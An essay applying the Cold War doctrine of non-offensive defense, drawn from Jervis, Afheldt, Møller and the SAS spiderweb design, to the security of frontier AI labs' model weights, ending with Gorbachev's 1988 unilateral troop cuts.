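# Non-offensive defense applied to the security of frontier AI labs

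## The security dilemma and the theft of AI models

Non-offensive defense is a military doctrine that came out of West European peace research during the Cold War. A state that follows it builds forces that can repel an attack but cannot launch one, so that it can protect itself without frightening its neighbors. Frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) and the governments that want to keep those models out of foreign hands now face a similar problem. A rival government may see even efforts to prevent theft as the first step in a bid for dominance, and act accordingly.

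### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. They start out more or less random, and during training a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model's output. To answer a question, a computer converts the question into numbers and combines them with the weights, by multiplying and adding, to produce a reply. The program that does this arithmetic is short by comparison, and much of it is standard. Most of what distinguishes one lab's model from another's is in the weights. They are also easy to carry, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

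A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the weights as the end-product of a lab's entire investment and warns that a foreign thief could wipe out what may be years of advantage and make racing between countries worse. A thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, then distribute the unrestricted version. The agenda may overstate the loss, since it argues for a particular remedy, hardware that holds the weights and enforces limits on their use. A copy is also worth a little less to the thief than the original is to the owner, because the thief needs chips to run it and does not acquire the staff who built it, while the owner goes on to train the next model. The advantage gained from a single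 theft therefore fades, unless the thief can steal each new model too.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier asks the model a large number of questions, often through the same service that paying customers use, and trains a new model on the answers. The new model misses whatever abilities the questions failed to draw out, and the copier still has to pay for a training run. Securing the weights does nothing to prevent this. A lab limits distillation mainly by monitoring its customers, showing them less, or refusing to serve some of them. For a rival country, this is considerably different from securing the weights, because refusing to serve its companies takes away something they could previously buy, while securing the weights takes away nothing that anyone outside the lab had a right to.

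### The security dilemma

Explanations of why a rival would object to security measures usually start from the fact that states have no higher authority to protect them. John Herz (1950) named the resulting problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side without such an authority have to worry about attack from one another. To escape the power of others, they gather more of their own, which makes the others less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst in turn. Herz described this as a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", which can arise even when nobody wants conquest.

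In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked what makes the security dilemma more or less severe. He observed that people within a country can put bars on their windows or move to a safer neighborhood without alarming anyone but criminals. States have fewer such harmless options. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate a colony. Its navy therefore threatened Japan, even though British ministers could sincerely say they did not want Japan to be insecure.

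Sincerity also does not reassure other states because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that is peaceful today may not be peaceful in ten years. Sincerity can even do harm, because a state that is sure of its own innocence can come to treat any objection as proof of the other side's guilt. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing at which Senator Tom Connally likened the treaty that founded NATO to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed.

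Protecting AI models from theft may threaten a rival state because being ahead in AI is so valuable. This is true even though a locked server room can't be used to attack anyone, which makes it look much more like a barred window than like the British navy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers expect the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be able to take over the world. It argues that this possibility alone risks an intense security dilemma and an arms race between the United States and China. It also notes the view that espionage would make any such lead short-lived. If both views are right, preventing theft makes the lead last longer and gives the state that is behind more to fear.

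The strength of this argument depends on how much a lead is worth. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite as an opposing view, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, a lead matters less, and so does the security that protects it. A rival would also find it hard to dismiss a lab's security as a private company's business, because in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AI that matches human abilities in every area.

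### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis traced the strength of the security dilemma to two variables. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. This affects arms races through cost. Jervis gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose that fifty cents of arms offsets each dollar the other side spends, and that all arms can be used for both attack and defense. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival feels safe again after adding $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and total extra spending never exceeds $200 million. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the same initial spending leads to responses of $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, with no natural end. An offensive advantage also makes crises more dangerous,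 because striking first works better than waiting.

The other variable is whether the two can be told apart: whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. If the first $100 million in the example goes on arms that cannot attack anyone, the rival has nothing to offset and the exchange stops there. For this reason Jervis thought that an advantage for the defense could only ease the dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures came close to abolishing it. ("Posture" here means the whole arrangement of forces, with their organization and plans, as opposed to any single weapon.)

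Diplomats between the world wars argued over whether anyone could draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied in effect that some weapons clearly fall on one side or the other even if the line is blurred. Jervis mostly sided with Simon. He defined a purely defensive weapon as one that keeps the enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land, such as a fortification. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they wait for the other side's planes, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield.

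Crossing the two variables gives four worlds.

| World | Which side has the advantage? | Can offense and defense be told apart? | What follows | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Offense | No | States that want only safety arm and act like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
| Second | Defense | No | A dilemma, but a milder one; states can often be safe together | Most of history: forts, backed by armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack |
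| Third | Offense | Yes | No dilemma as such, but aggression may pay; arming for attack gives warning | Hypothetical: both sides rely on missile submarines, and hunting submarines has become easy |
| Fourth | Defense | Yes | Doubly stable | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons |

Submarine-launched missiles help explain the third row, a case Jervis thought unlikely to arise. In his day they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they are little help in finding other submarines. A state that owned them could retaliate but could not easily disarm its rival. To do that, it would also need anti-submarine forces, and it could show restraint by not buying them. If those forces worked very well, though, even a state that meant no harm would be strongly tempted to buy them.

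Europe before the First World War appears in two rows because its leaders misjudged the military technology. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they raced to mobilize. Had they known better, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Something similar could happen with AI. A government convinced that a foreign lab's security conceals a bid for dominance will respond as if the bid were real, even if the lab's engineers know that the security is purely defensive.

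### Two ways to misjudge a rival

The discussion so far has concerned states that would settle for safety, but some states want more. Two models of how wars start differ on this point. In the spiral model, threats meant to make a rival behave better frighten or anger it instead. The rival hardens, the first state concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with modest differences end up in a confrontation. In the deterrence model, concessions meant to calm a rival persuade it that threats work, so it demands more and may disbelieve the warning that is finally serious. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) took the First World War as a rough example of the spiral model and the Second as a rough example of the deterrence model, while warning that neither war fits its model closely. He argued that the two camps disagree less about theory than about what the other state wants, and that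 either mistake can lead to war. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, while conciliation is safer with a state that believes its own claims are just. Concessions are riskier when they hand over resources that make the other side stronger and so let it raise its aims.

Model weights look like a resource of that kind, since a capable model can help its holder build the next one. This is a strong reason not to leave them poorly guarded as a gesture of goodwill. A spiral is also hard to recognize from outside. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, but Jervis thought the steps mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China and the United States would fight to prevent it.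 Since nobody can be sure whether a rival is aggressive or merely afraid, he wanted policies that would deter an aggressor without provoking a frightened state, and that would not fail disastrously if the guess proved wrong. He did not think that either governments or scholars had worked out how to design such policies.

Strong protection for model weights seems to fit the idea of non-offensive defense unusually well, because it denies an aggressor the weights without threatening anyone. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) lists an unambiguously defensive posture among the ways that states can find common ground. However, protecting weights is not unambiguously defensive.

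### What a wall can show

Jervis wrote in 1978 that "Hitler as well as Maginot built a line of forts". France intended to stay behind its frontier defenses, which were named after its minister André Maginot. Germany's forts, though immobile, helped free it to act in the east. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister remarked in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies once the western fortifications were finished and they saw that France could not enter Germany.

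A wall by itself is therefore a poor signal of intentions, because cautious and ambitious states both have reason to build one. A rival can infer a state's intentions from an action only if a state with other intentions would be less likely to take it. Motives are also hard to infer from conduct because, as Jervis pointed out in 2001, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Forts, however, are only one part of a country's military posture. Jervis judged that a country with little beyond fortifications, immovable artillery and just enough soldiers to hold them could hardly threaten its neighbors, but that the same forts would have a different meaning if the country also had tanks and heavy mobile artillery.

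For an AI lab, "offense" can mean the theft of a model, which the lab's security is meant to stop, or whatever the lab's government might do with the model, which is what a rival fears. Security that could withstand the most capable states, the top level on the five-level scale of the research organization RAND, would prevent the theft but leave the rival's fear unaddressed. Whether anything can be done about that fear depends on who runs the security, what else they do, and how much of this an outsider can check. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that hardware with custody of the weights could also support verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it, though a rival would have to trust the hardware.

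A lab with strong security may simply be protecting its models from theft, or it may belong to a state that is preparing to dominate its rivals. Can the security be designed so that a rival can tell which?

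## Non-offensive defense as West European researchers designed it

During the Cold War, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across the border that divided Germany. Both called their forces defensive, but each kept enough tanks within reach of the border to make the other doubt it. Researchers in West Germany and neighboring countries wanted an army that any competent officer on the other side could see was unfit to invade.

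### Afheldt's two rules

The German peace researcher Horst Afheldt worked out the idea in a 1976 book, *Verteidigung und Frieden* ("Defense and Peace"). He started from the theory of nuclear deterrence, which holds that two nuclear powers are safest when neither can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Neither side then gains by firing early, and neither has to worry that the other will. Afheldt wanted conventional forces to have the same property. He concluded that an army should not threaten the enemy in a way that gives it a reason to strike first. He also concluded that an army should not offer concentrated targets, so he proposed dispersing it across the whole country in very small units.

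A tank division near the border breaks both rules. The other side has reason to fear it, because it could lead an invasion, and can act on that fear, because a few well-aimed missiles could wreck it where it stands. The same number of soldiers in small teams, hidden in woods and villages, would give the enemy neither the motive nor the opportunity to attack. Bjørn Møller, the Danish peace researcher who coined the term "non-offensive defense", called the rule against threatening the enemy the non-provocation principle and considered it the more important of the two.

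NATO's planning moved in the opposite direction. In 1982 the US Army adopted the AirLand Battle doctrine, under which large reserves would counterattack the flanks and rear of an invading force. NATO also planned to strike Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. According to *After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990), commanders of the many heavy units stationed well back from the border would want to move them 50 kilometers or more to the east as soon as war seemed possible. Political leaders could delay the move and risk being unprepared, or allow it and look as though they were about to attack. Science for Peace, a Canadian organization, warned of a "hair-trigger situation" in which NATO might strike first because it misread a signal or thought war had become inevitable. Soviet suspicion also had some basis. In *An Option of Offense in the Defense of Europe*, a paper for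 the US Air War College, Bolin argued that an offensive element was ingrained in NATO's strategy, despite the alliance's claims to be purely defensive.

### Common security

The doctrine gained a political rationale in 1982, when an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published the report *Common Security*. The Palme Commission argued that in the nuclear age neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense. It called for restraint partly out of respect for other states and partly "in selfish recognition that security can be attained only by common action".

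Møller preferred to base common security on self-interest, though some readers took it as a call to sacrifice national interests for the common good. He argued that a state does not need to care about its rival, but does need to think at least two steps ahead and consider how the rival will respond to its plans. On this view, non-offensive defense is common security in military form, with forces that stay under national command and serve the national interest. These forces would also reduce the need for nuclear weapons, since an alliance that can stop an invasion without them has less reason to threaten to use them first.

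The selfish version, however, depends on a stalemate. Neither superpower could hope to win a nuclear war, so neither could solve its security problem by defeating the other. Møller conceded that this did not hold everywhere, since he saw no obvious reason why China could not decisively defeat Vietnam, or why Russia could not defeat Estonia. A large state in that position may still be wise to show restraint, but it does not need to.

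### What makes a posture defensive

Møller gave non-offensive defense an absolute and a relative definition. Under the absolute definition, it is a posture and strategy with enough defensive capability and no offensive capability. Under the relative definition, it is a process in which a state strengthens its defensive capability while weakening its offensive capability. Hardly any state could meet the absolute definition, since even a lightly armed force can usually invade some other state. The relative definition is more useful because it lets an observer tell whether a state is moving in the right direction.

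Both definitions deliberately avoid mentioning weapons. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung had tried to classify them. His *Transarmament* (1984) defined a defensive weapon as one with a limited range and area of destruction, which a state can therefore essentially use only on its own territory. All other weapons are offensive under this definition. An outsider can apply this test without guessing at anyone's intentions, but the result depends on where the weapon is. A missile with a range of 40 kilometers is defensive in the middle of a large country but can hit another country's towns from the border, and a truck can move it there overnight.

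Møller thought it was a mistake to try to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. No weapon is defensive in itself, he argued, since an invading army needs anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles too. He applied the terms only to strategy and to the military posture as a whole. An offensive strategy takes the war into the enemy's country, while a defensive one aims only to repel the attack and restore the situation that existed before it. A posture is offensive if it would allow the state to carry out an offensive strategy, which depends as much on supplies, transport and the mix of professional soldiers and reservists as on weapons. A defensive strategy can include many attacks. A tank commander who ambushes an invading column on home soil is still defending, and Møller thought that an army that always waited for the enemy to strike first would lose.

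The same army can therefore be offensive toward one neighbor and defensive toward another. Vietnam, for example, could invade Cambodia but not China. No one could mount a large invasion in Central Europe without heavy armor, but in other regions much lighter forces might be enough, and the roads and bridges might not carry tanks. No single list of permitted equipment would make every state harmless, so a judgment about posture has to start from what one particular state could do to another.

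### Mutual defensive superiority

Diplomats have usually looked for stability in balance, meaning that both sides have equal forces. Møller argued that equal forces are both too little and too much. They are too little because a surprise attack can overwhelm a defender of the same size, and too much because a well-prepared defender can hold with less. He proposed a different condition, mutual defensive superiority. If D stands for a state's strength when it defends its own territory, O for its strength when it invades, and A and B for two rivals, the condition is:

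D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A

Each state's defense has to be stronger than the other state's offense. The two states don't need equal offensive strength or the same number of soldiers or tanks.

For example, suppose that A and B have identical armies, each with a defensive strength of 100 and an offensive strength of 120 (the numbers are invented). Offensive strength is higher because surprise lets an attacker mass its tanks where the defense is weak. Each side then disbands some tank units and spends the savings on mines, prepared positions and local infantry, which cuts its offensive strength to 60 and raises its defensive strength to 130.

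| Situation | A's defense against B's offense | B's defense against A's offense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 against 120 | 100 against 120 | Perfect balance, but whoever attacks first wins |
| Only A restructures | 130 against 120 | 100 against 60 | Neither can invade successfully |
| Both restructure | 130 against 60 | 130 against 60 | Neither can invade, by a wide margin |

The middle row shows why some advocates wanted NATO to restructure without waiting for an agreement. A becomes safer even though B has done nothing, and B no longer has to fear A. But A's margin is thin. If B's offense is ten percent stronger than A thinks, it comes to 132 and the invasion succeeds. Once both have restructured, each could underestimate the other's offense by half and still be safe. B could also add a few tank units without forcing A to respond, which removes much of the pressure that drives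 the arms race.

Non-offensive defense depends on whether a state can strengthen its defense by giving up offense. Tanks serve both purposes, so disbanding them weakens both at first, and their replacements must more than make up the defensive loss. Møller believed that they usually could. He cited the nineteenth-century theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who considered defense the stronger form of combat, and a rule of thumb that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength. The defender can also store supplies in advance, train on the ground where it will fight and count on the population's help. It saves money by not buying the transport, mobile air defenses and long-range strike weapons that an invasion requires. However, Møller acknowledged that the three-to-one rule applies to single engagements, not whole wars, and fails when the attacker achieves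 surprise, so it supports his case less than it seems to. Working out the numbers for a real country would require field trials and simulations.

### Area defense and the spider in its web

Area defense follows Afheldt's rules most closely. In his 1976 design, small teams of "techno-commandos" with modern precision weapons would cover the country, with no armored force behind them. The design poses almost no offensive threat because it is immobile, but immobility is also its main weakness. Once an invader has broken through, teams elsewhere cannot move to close the gap. In 1983, Afheldt added a mobile armored component in a transitional version called "porcupine defense".

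That brought back the original problem, since forces mobile enough to chase an invader can also invade. The most detailed solution came from the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS, after its German initials), which the social scientist Lutz Unterseher organized in Bonn in 1980. Knight, who later joined the group, writes in *Beyond pleasant lunches* (2026) that its members included serving and retired soldiers, physicists, parliamentarians and trade unionists from nine countries. The group proposed an army in two parts, a stationary "web" of light infantry and a mobile "spider" of armored units that could fight well only inside the web.

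In *The spiderweb defense*, Grin and Unterseher (1988) proposed a web of 450 West German infantry battalions, about 300,000 soldiers. The spider would have 150 mobile battalions, 70 of them West German and the rest from NATO allies. With its artillery and supply troops, it would total 200,000 soldiers. Including rear guards and reserves, West Germany would need 800,000 soldiers in wartime, about 200,000 fewer than under the plans at the time.

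An invader would first cross a belt of mines and sensors 14 kilometers deep, under artillery fire. Behind it would be the web, up to 72 kilometers deep. A third of the infantry battalions, all active-duty soldiers, would hold the front half. The other two thirds, mostly local reservists who could reach their positions within a day, would hold the rear half, so the web would grow denser as the invader advanced. Each small team would have several fortified positions and would fight mainly with mines, mortars and other short-range weapons. The infantry would slow the invader and force it onto a few routes, which would reveal where the main attack was heading. Mobile units would then strike the sides of the columns in short raids and withdraw. As the invader slowed, these units would block its path and attack its flanks.

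The infantry web would also support the mobile units, or spider. It would supply them from hidden depots, scout for them, carry their messages over underground lines and jam enemy sensors. An armored battalion that crossed the border would lose this support and soon run short of fuel, ammunition and information. Grin and Unterseher therefore called the concept "unambiguously defensive", even though some of its units, taken alone, were as offensive as any NATO had.

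That claim is too strong, because a government could give its mobile units their own supply trucks and communications, though this would take time and others might notice. Over half of the mobile battalions would also belong to allies, whose armies had their own supply systems. Conetta and Knight expected the web to let the United States trim some of the supply organization behind its units, which would leave a Soviet planner wondering about the rest. Dependence on the web makes an invasion harder and slower to prepare but not impossible, so the design fits Møller's relative definition better than his absolute one.

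The evidence that the design would have worked is modest. SAS analysts calculated in 1988 that the force could defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 kilometers of the border. In one computer simulation, SAS-style infantry without mobile support wore down three successive Soviet regiments before they could advance 80 kilometers, nearly the combined depth of the mine belt and web. In another, a mobile SAS regiment with artillery but no web stopped the same force within 20 kilometers. Conetta and Knight found these results supportive but wanted many more trials. Neither simulation tested the spider and web together, although the whole argument for the design depends on that combination.

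Several other German designs also combined light infantry with armor, but kept the two apart. Albrecht von Müller proposed a border zone of sensors and automatic weapons, then 25 kilometers of infantry, then nearly as many armored units as NATO already had. Andreas von Bülow and the retired general Jochen Löser each proposed a "shield" of infantry and a "sword" of armor. Conetta and Knight objected that a conventional tank force behind a thin layer of infantry would reassure nobody, because the tanks could drive through their own infantry's positions. They preferred the SAS model because it limited the tanks through what they depended on. Keeping tanks back from the border matters less, since they can cover the distance in a day.

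### Other ways to leave out the offense

Unterseher's colleagues designed a variant for countries, for example in the Middle East, that have long borders and too few soldiers to cover all their territory. These countries would instead defend strongholds, typically on the approaches to the capital and other large cities. Fire from the strongholds would push an invader into the gaps between them, where mobile units would be waiting. The drawback is that the country gives up some ground at the start.

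A border barrier is meant to prevent any such loss. In the "fire barrier" of Norbert Hannig, a West German lieutenant colonel, modern weapons would saturate a strip along the frontier with fire, and poorer countries could build a simpler version out of fortifications and obstacles. Møller considered a barrier strictly defensive even if the state also had long-range missiles, provided that it had no mobile army to take and hold ground. By Galtung's test it would not be defensive, because such missiles reach far beyond the state's own territory. Galtung's view seems better if the rival mainly fears destruction, and Møller's if it mainly fears conquest. A barrier can also fail all at once, as it did in 1940, when German tanks went through the Ardennes forest, past the end of France's Maginot Line. Unterseher's essay *Variables of War* (2026) blames both the unfinished line and the French decision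 to send the most modern forces elsewhere.

The "missing link" approach changes much less. A state keeps its existing army but gives up one or more components that an invasion needs and a defense can manage without. An army without bridging equipment, for instance, cannot easily cross a neighbor's rivers, but at home it can use bridges its own side controls. A state could also give up mobile air defenses, since fixed ones can protect troops at home. This approach is cheap and easy to explain, but a state that has given up only one component may be able to buy it back quickly or borrow it from an ally.

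Disengagement moves an army's equipment without changing it. Both sides withdraw their tanks from the border and defend the tank-free zone with anti-tank infantry. A tank that appears in the zone is then a warning, which gives the other side time to mobilize. A state can also lower the readiness of its forces by relying more on reservists or by storing ammunition away from the weapons. Such an army needs days or weeks to prepare an attack, and the preparations are hard to hide.

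Møller saw a serious danger in both measures. In a crisis, a frightened government might move its tanks back toward the border to defend itself. Its rival would see tanks entering the forbidden zone, which both sides had agreed to treat as a sign of attack. The arrangement meant to warn of aggression would then produce a false alarm when one is most dangerous. Møller concluded, counterintuitively, that it may be safer to keep the most offensive units near their combat positions and ready to fight, and to keep the plainly defensive ones in the rear at low readiness, because mobilizing those would alarm nobody. The SAS design comes close to this, since its mobile units already stand inside the web and the infantry it would call up can barely leave their own district.

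### Could it stop a determined attack?

Military critics objected that a defender who stays on its own territory lets the attacker choose the time and place of every battle. Grin and Unterseher replied that the critics were confusing initiative with movement, and that a side has the initiative when it defines the situation the other must respond to. Their example was Ruth in the Old Testament, who lies down at Boaz's feet and leaves him no choice but to marry her. An invader in the web would meet a different mixture of mines, false signals and sudden raids every few kilometers, and would spend its time reacting. This is a fair answer for the battle itself, but the attacker still decides whether and when the war begins.

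Other critics doubted that light infantry could survive a large offensive, because the attacker might concentrate its artillery on a few battalions and blast a corridor through the web. Conetta and Knight estimated how much ammunition that would take. Soviet planning tables implied that a standard battalion, dug in over 7 square kilometers, would lose 3 percent of its soldiers for every 100 tons of shells. A battalion in the front half of the web would occupy 144 square kilometers. If losses fell in proportion, the rate would be about 0.15 percent, but they used a more cautious 0.7 percent. An attacker would then need nearly 4,300 tons to inflict losses of 30 percent, the level at which a battalion normally stops being effective, and over 7,000 tons for 50 percent, which they thought more realistic for units that can fight independently. Clearing a sector 12 kilometers wide and 36 deep would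 use up most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army.

The 0.7 percent figure is an assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. At the original 3 percent, 1,000 tons would be enough to neutralize a battalion. Dispersal on this scale must help a good deal, since most shells would land in empty fields, but no one had measured how much it helps.

Conetta and Knight gave more weight to an attack in which artillery pins down the web's infantry while enemy infantry moves in to clear them out. A 1985 study by the Dutch defense ministry had found that such attacks could badly damage defenses focused on stopping tanks. Conetta and Knight answered that most of the web's teams would escape the barrage and could direct fire onto the approaching infantry. The attacker would also have to advance at walking pace through minefields, which would give the mobile units time to gather.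 Afheldt's original design had no mobile units, so this reply works for the SAS model but not for area defense in general.

### The case for striking back

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington rejected the premise that NATO should limit itself to defense. He argued that an aggressor facing only a defense can work out its worst outcome, which is to lose some or all of its invading force and keep everything it had at home. If NATO promised to answer an invasion with an immediate offensive into Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union would risk its control of the countries there, which it valued far more than an invading force. It would also have to hold back troops to protect them.

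One practical objection to Huntington's proposal, raised in a chapter of *Military Strategy In Transition*, edited by Dunn (1984), was that NATO's invasion force might be in Prague while the Warsaw Pact was in Frankfurt, across NATO's supply lines. Grin and Unterseher raised a more basic objection, that an army which counterattacks into the territory of a nuclear power or its allies risks nuclear retaliation, however irrational that would be. They also cited a historical study by the political scientist John Mearsheimer as evidence that retaliatory forces do not help to prevent wars. In their view, the best way to deter an aggressor that expects a quick victory is to make it doubt that it will get one.

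Huntington's argument is strongest when the opponent wants conquest and is willing to risk an army for it, and weakest when the opponent mainly fears attack. The forces he wanted would look the same whether they were about to retaliate or to strike first.

A purely defensive army has a further problem if the enemy captures some territory and stops. The invader can dig in, and the defender must attack prepared positions without the advantages its system relies on. The SAS mobile units could counterattack inside West Germany, and Møller's definition allows this because restoring the original border is a defensive aim. But they were built for short raids on a moving enemy caught in the web. If the web had already failed in some region, retaking it would require the kind of heavy force that the doctrine removes. The best reply is that a defense that holds near the border seldom has to retake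 much, but this reply is only as strong as the evidence that the defense will hold.

### Small neighbors and distant allies

Large countries need mobile forces to cover their own territory, and those forces can often overrun a small neighbor. Restructuring does not fix this. With the earlier numbers, if A is four times the size of B and both restructure in the same way, A's offense falls to 240 and B's defense rises to 130, so A could still overrun B. Tying the large state's mobile forces to a web at home, as in the SAS model, reduces the danger, because Russian units, for example, would then move much less easily in Estonia than in Russia. Møller accepted that this would not remove the danger. Small states would still need outside help, either from an alliance or from a collective security system, in which all members promise to defend any member that is attacked.

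An army that can fight only at home, however, cannot rescue an ally, so its promise to do so is not credible. Møller proposed dividing the components needed for a rescue among several countries. One might contribute aircraft carriers, another fighter-bombers and a third long-range transport. Only a joint task force could then mount an offensive, and each member would remain non-offensive by itself. This arrangement applies the missing-link idea to an alliance. Its drawback is that any member holding an essential component can stop a rescue by refusing to take part. Outsiders may also find it little comfort, since the alliance as a whole can still attack.

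### Who should go first

Most advocates distrusted negotiated arms control because they expected negotiators to look for balance and then argue endlessly over how to measure it. Some wanted NATO to restructure alone. Others favored a gradual approach in which one side makes a limited reduction without conditions, invites the other to do the same, and continues if the other side follows. According to Carl Conetta's report of a January 1989 workshop in Washington, Unterseher warned that cutting forces without restructuring them could leave both sides more exposed to surprise attack. The political scientist Barry Posen agreed but did not think a large shift to the SAS model was feasible at that point. He thought step-by-step reductions and restructuring by both sides might work.

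Møller pointed out that the researchers had addressed all of these proposals mainly to NATO, which he considered clearly the more defensive of the two alliances, even though Soviet strategy most needed to change. They had seen little point in urging Moscow to give up its offensive capabilities. By the time of the workshop, Mikhail Gorbachev had already announced that the Soviet Union would begin to do so.

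## The Soviet turn to a defensive posture, 1986 to 1990

When Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the Soviet economy had been slowing for a decade, and the armed forces took a far larger share of it than in the United States. In early 1986 he told a Communist Party congress that the country needed only "reasonable sufficiency" in defense. The phrase helped justify cuts but didn't specify what sort of army the country would keep. West European researchers had proposed an answer, non-offensive defense, and some of the people around Gorbachev were interested in it.

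### How the idea reached Moscow

In June 1986, scientists from both blocs met in Budapest for a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on arms control. The Danish researcher Anders Boserup, Albrecht von Müller of West Germany, and Robert Neild of Cambridge University led a working group there on non-offensive defense. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, recalls first encountering the idea there. He was already meeting regularly with scientists who advised Gorbachev, and he invited all three working group leaders to speak at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of the Soviet institute that studied the United States and Canada, already favored non-offensive defense and urged von Hippel to include it in his public report to Gorbachev.

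Neild doubted that Pugwash was the right channel because the Soviet scientists who attended seemed to have no serious connection to policymakers, he told Metta Spencer (1994) in *Robert Neild (nonoffensive defence), 1994*. He and Boserup therefore arrived early for the forum and made their case to Georgi Arbatov, Kokoshin's superior. Arbatov told them to forget about Pugwash and come back as a small group. They returned in May with a group that included von Müller and von Hippel, and spent several days with Kokoshin and other Soviet experts. Von Hippel credits the American disarmament campaigner Randall Forsberg with organizing the May workshop. He thinks the visitors suggested that the Soviet Union start by removing 1,000 tanks unilaterally.

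Soviet officials obtained written work by a less official route. Knight writes that an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn, who turned out to be a KGB agent, began taking Lutz Unterseher to lunch in January 1987 and asked him for unpublished papers on restructuring armies. Knight thinks the request came from Kokoshin or the diplomat Lev Mendelevich, or both. As ambassador to Denmark, Mendelevich had told his staff to collect writings on non-offensive defense, and he now ran the foreign ministry's planning department.

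According to Neild, Mendelevich also suggested a way to settle the meaning of "reasonable sufficiency". The Western group would write to Gorbachev to ask what the phrase meant, and would tell Mendelevich and Arbatov when the letter was coming so that the two could draft a reply saying it meant defensive sufficiency only. Von Hippel remembers proposing the letter himself in September 1987, but Neild had kept a note from August in which he passed on Mendelevich's suggestion, so the idea probably began in Moscow.

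Boserup, Neild, von Hippel and von Müller sent Gorbachev their letter on October 10. The Federation of American Scientists printed it with his answer in *Arms Control in Europe*. They argued that smaller armies with the same composition could still invade. They proposed that both alliances reduce their tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had. They also asked the Soviet government to publish its own weapons figures. Gorbachev replied in November that their ideas were "very close to our understanding of the problem". He wrote that armed forces should have what they need to repel aggression, in a form they could not use for attack.

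If Mendelevich kept to his plan, the reply is weak evidence of what Gorbachev thought, but better evidence that the reformers wanted a definition with his signature on it to use against the generals. Neild told Spencer, "They were using us to get ideas with which to fight an internal battle."

### The speech of December 7, 1988

The letter still assumed that both sides would cut together. Negotiators in Vienna had been trying to arrange that since 1973 without success. In June 1988 Arbatov suggested to Gorbachev that a unilateral step, such as a large reduction in tanks, would impress European opinion. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that Gorbachev decided on unilateral cuts in late October, with a very small circle of advisers. On November 3 he told the full Politburo, the party's ruling council, with the defense minister present, but gave no numbers.

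Five weeks later, Gorbachev (1988) gave the figures in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*. The Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. In total, Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. The remaining divisions would get a new structure that he called "unambiguously defensive".

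### Why withdrawals counted for more than declarations

The Warsaw Pact had already declared its doctrine defensive, but NATO governments had not relaxed, since a state planning an invasion would say the same. Such a state would be much less willing to send home the forces it needed to invade. The proportions of the cut also suggested defensive intent. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* estimated that about 500,000 Soviet troops were stationed in the three countries, so the withdrawal removed about a tenth of them, along with about half of the Soviet tanks in Eastern Europe. The river-crossing units were a "missing link" of the kind Møller had described.

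In September 1989 the Director of Central Intelligence, whose office also produced *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), estimated that NATO would have four to five weeks' warning of the most likely kind of attack. The announced Soviet cuts, once complete, would add about two weeks, because Moscow would have to rely more on understrength divisions from the western Soviet Union. NATO would gain this time whether or not Gorbachev was sincere, and would keep it under a hard-line successor at least until he moved the tanks back.

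The cuts were also informative because American analysts had not expected them and so had reason to revise their picture of the Soviet Union. Two weeks before the speech, US intelligence judged that Moscow would prefer to trade reductions with NATO. While Gorbachev was speaking, the CIA analyst Douglas MacEachin told a Senate committee that his colleagues had struggled to get others to consider even the possibility of unilateral cuts of 50,000 to 60,000 troops.

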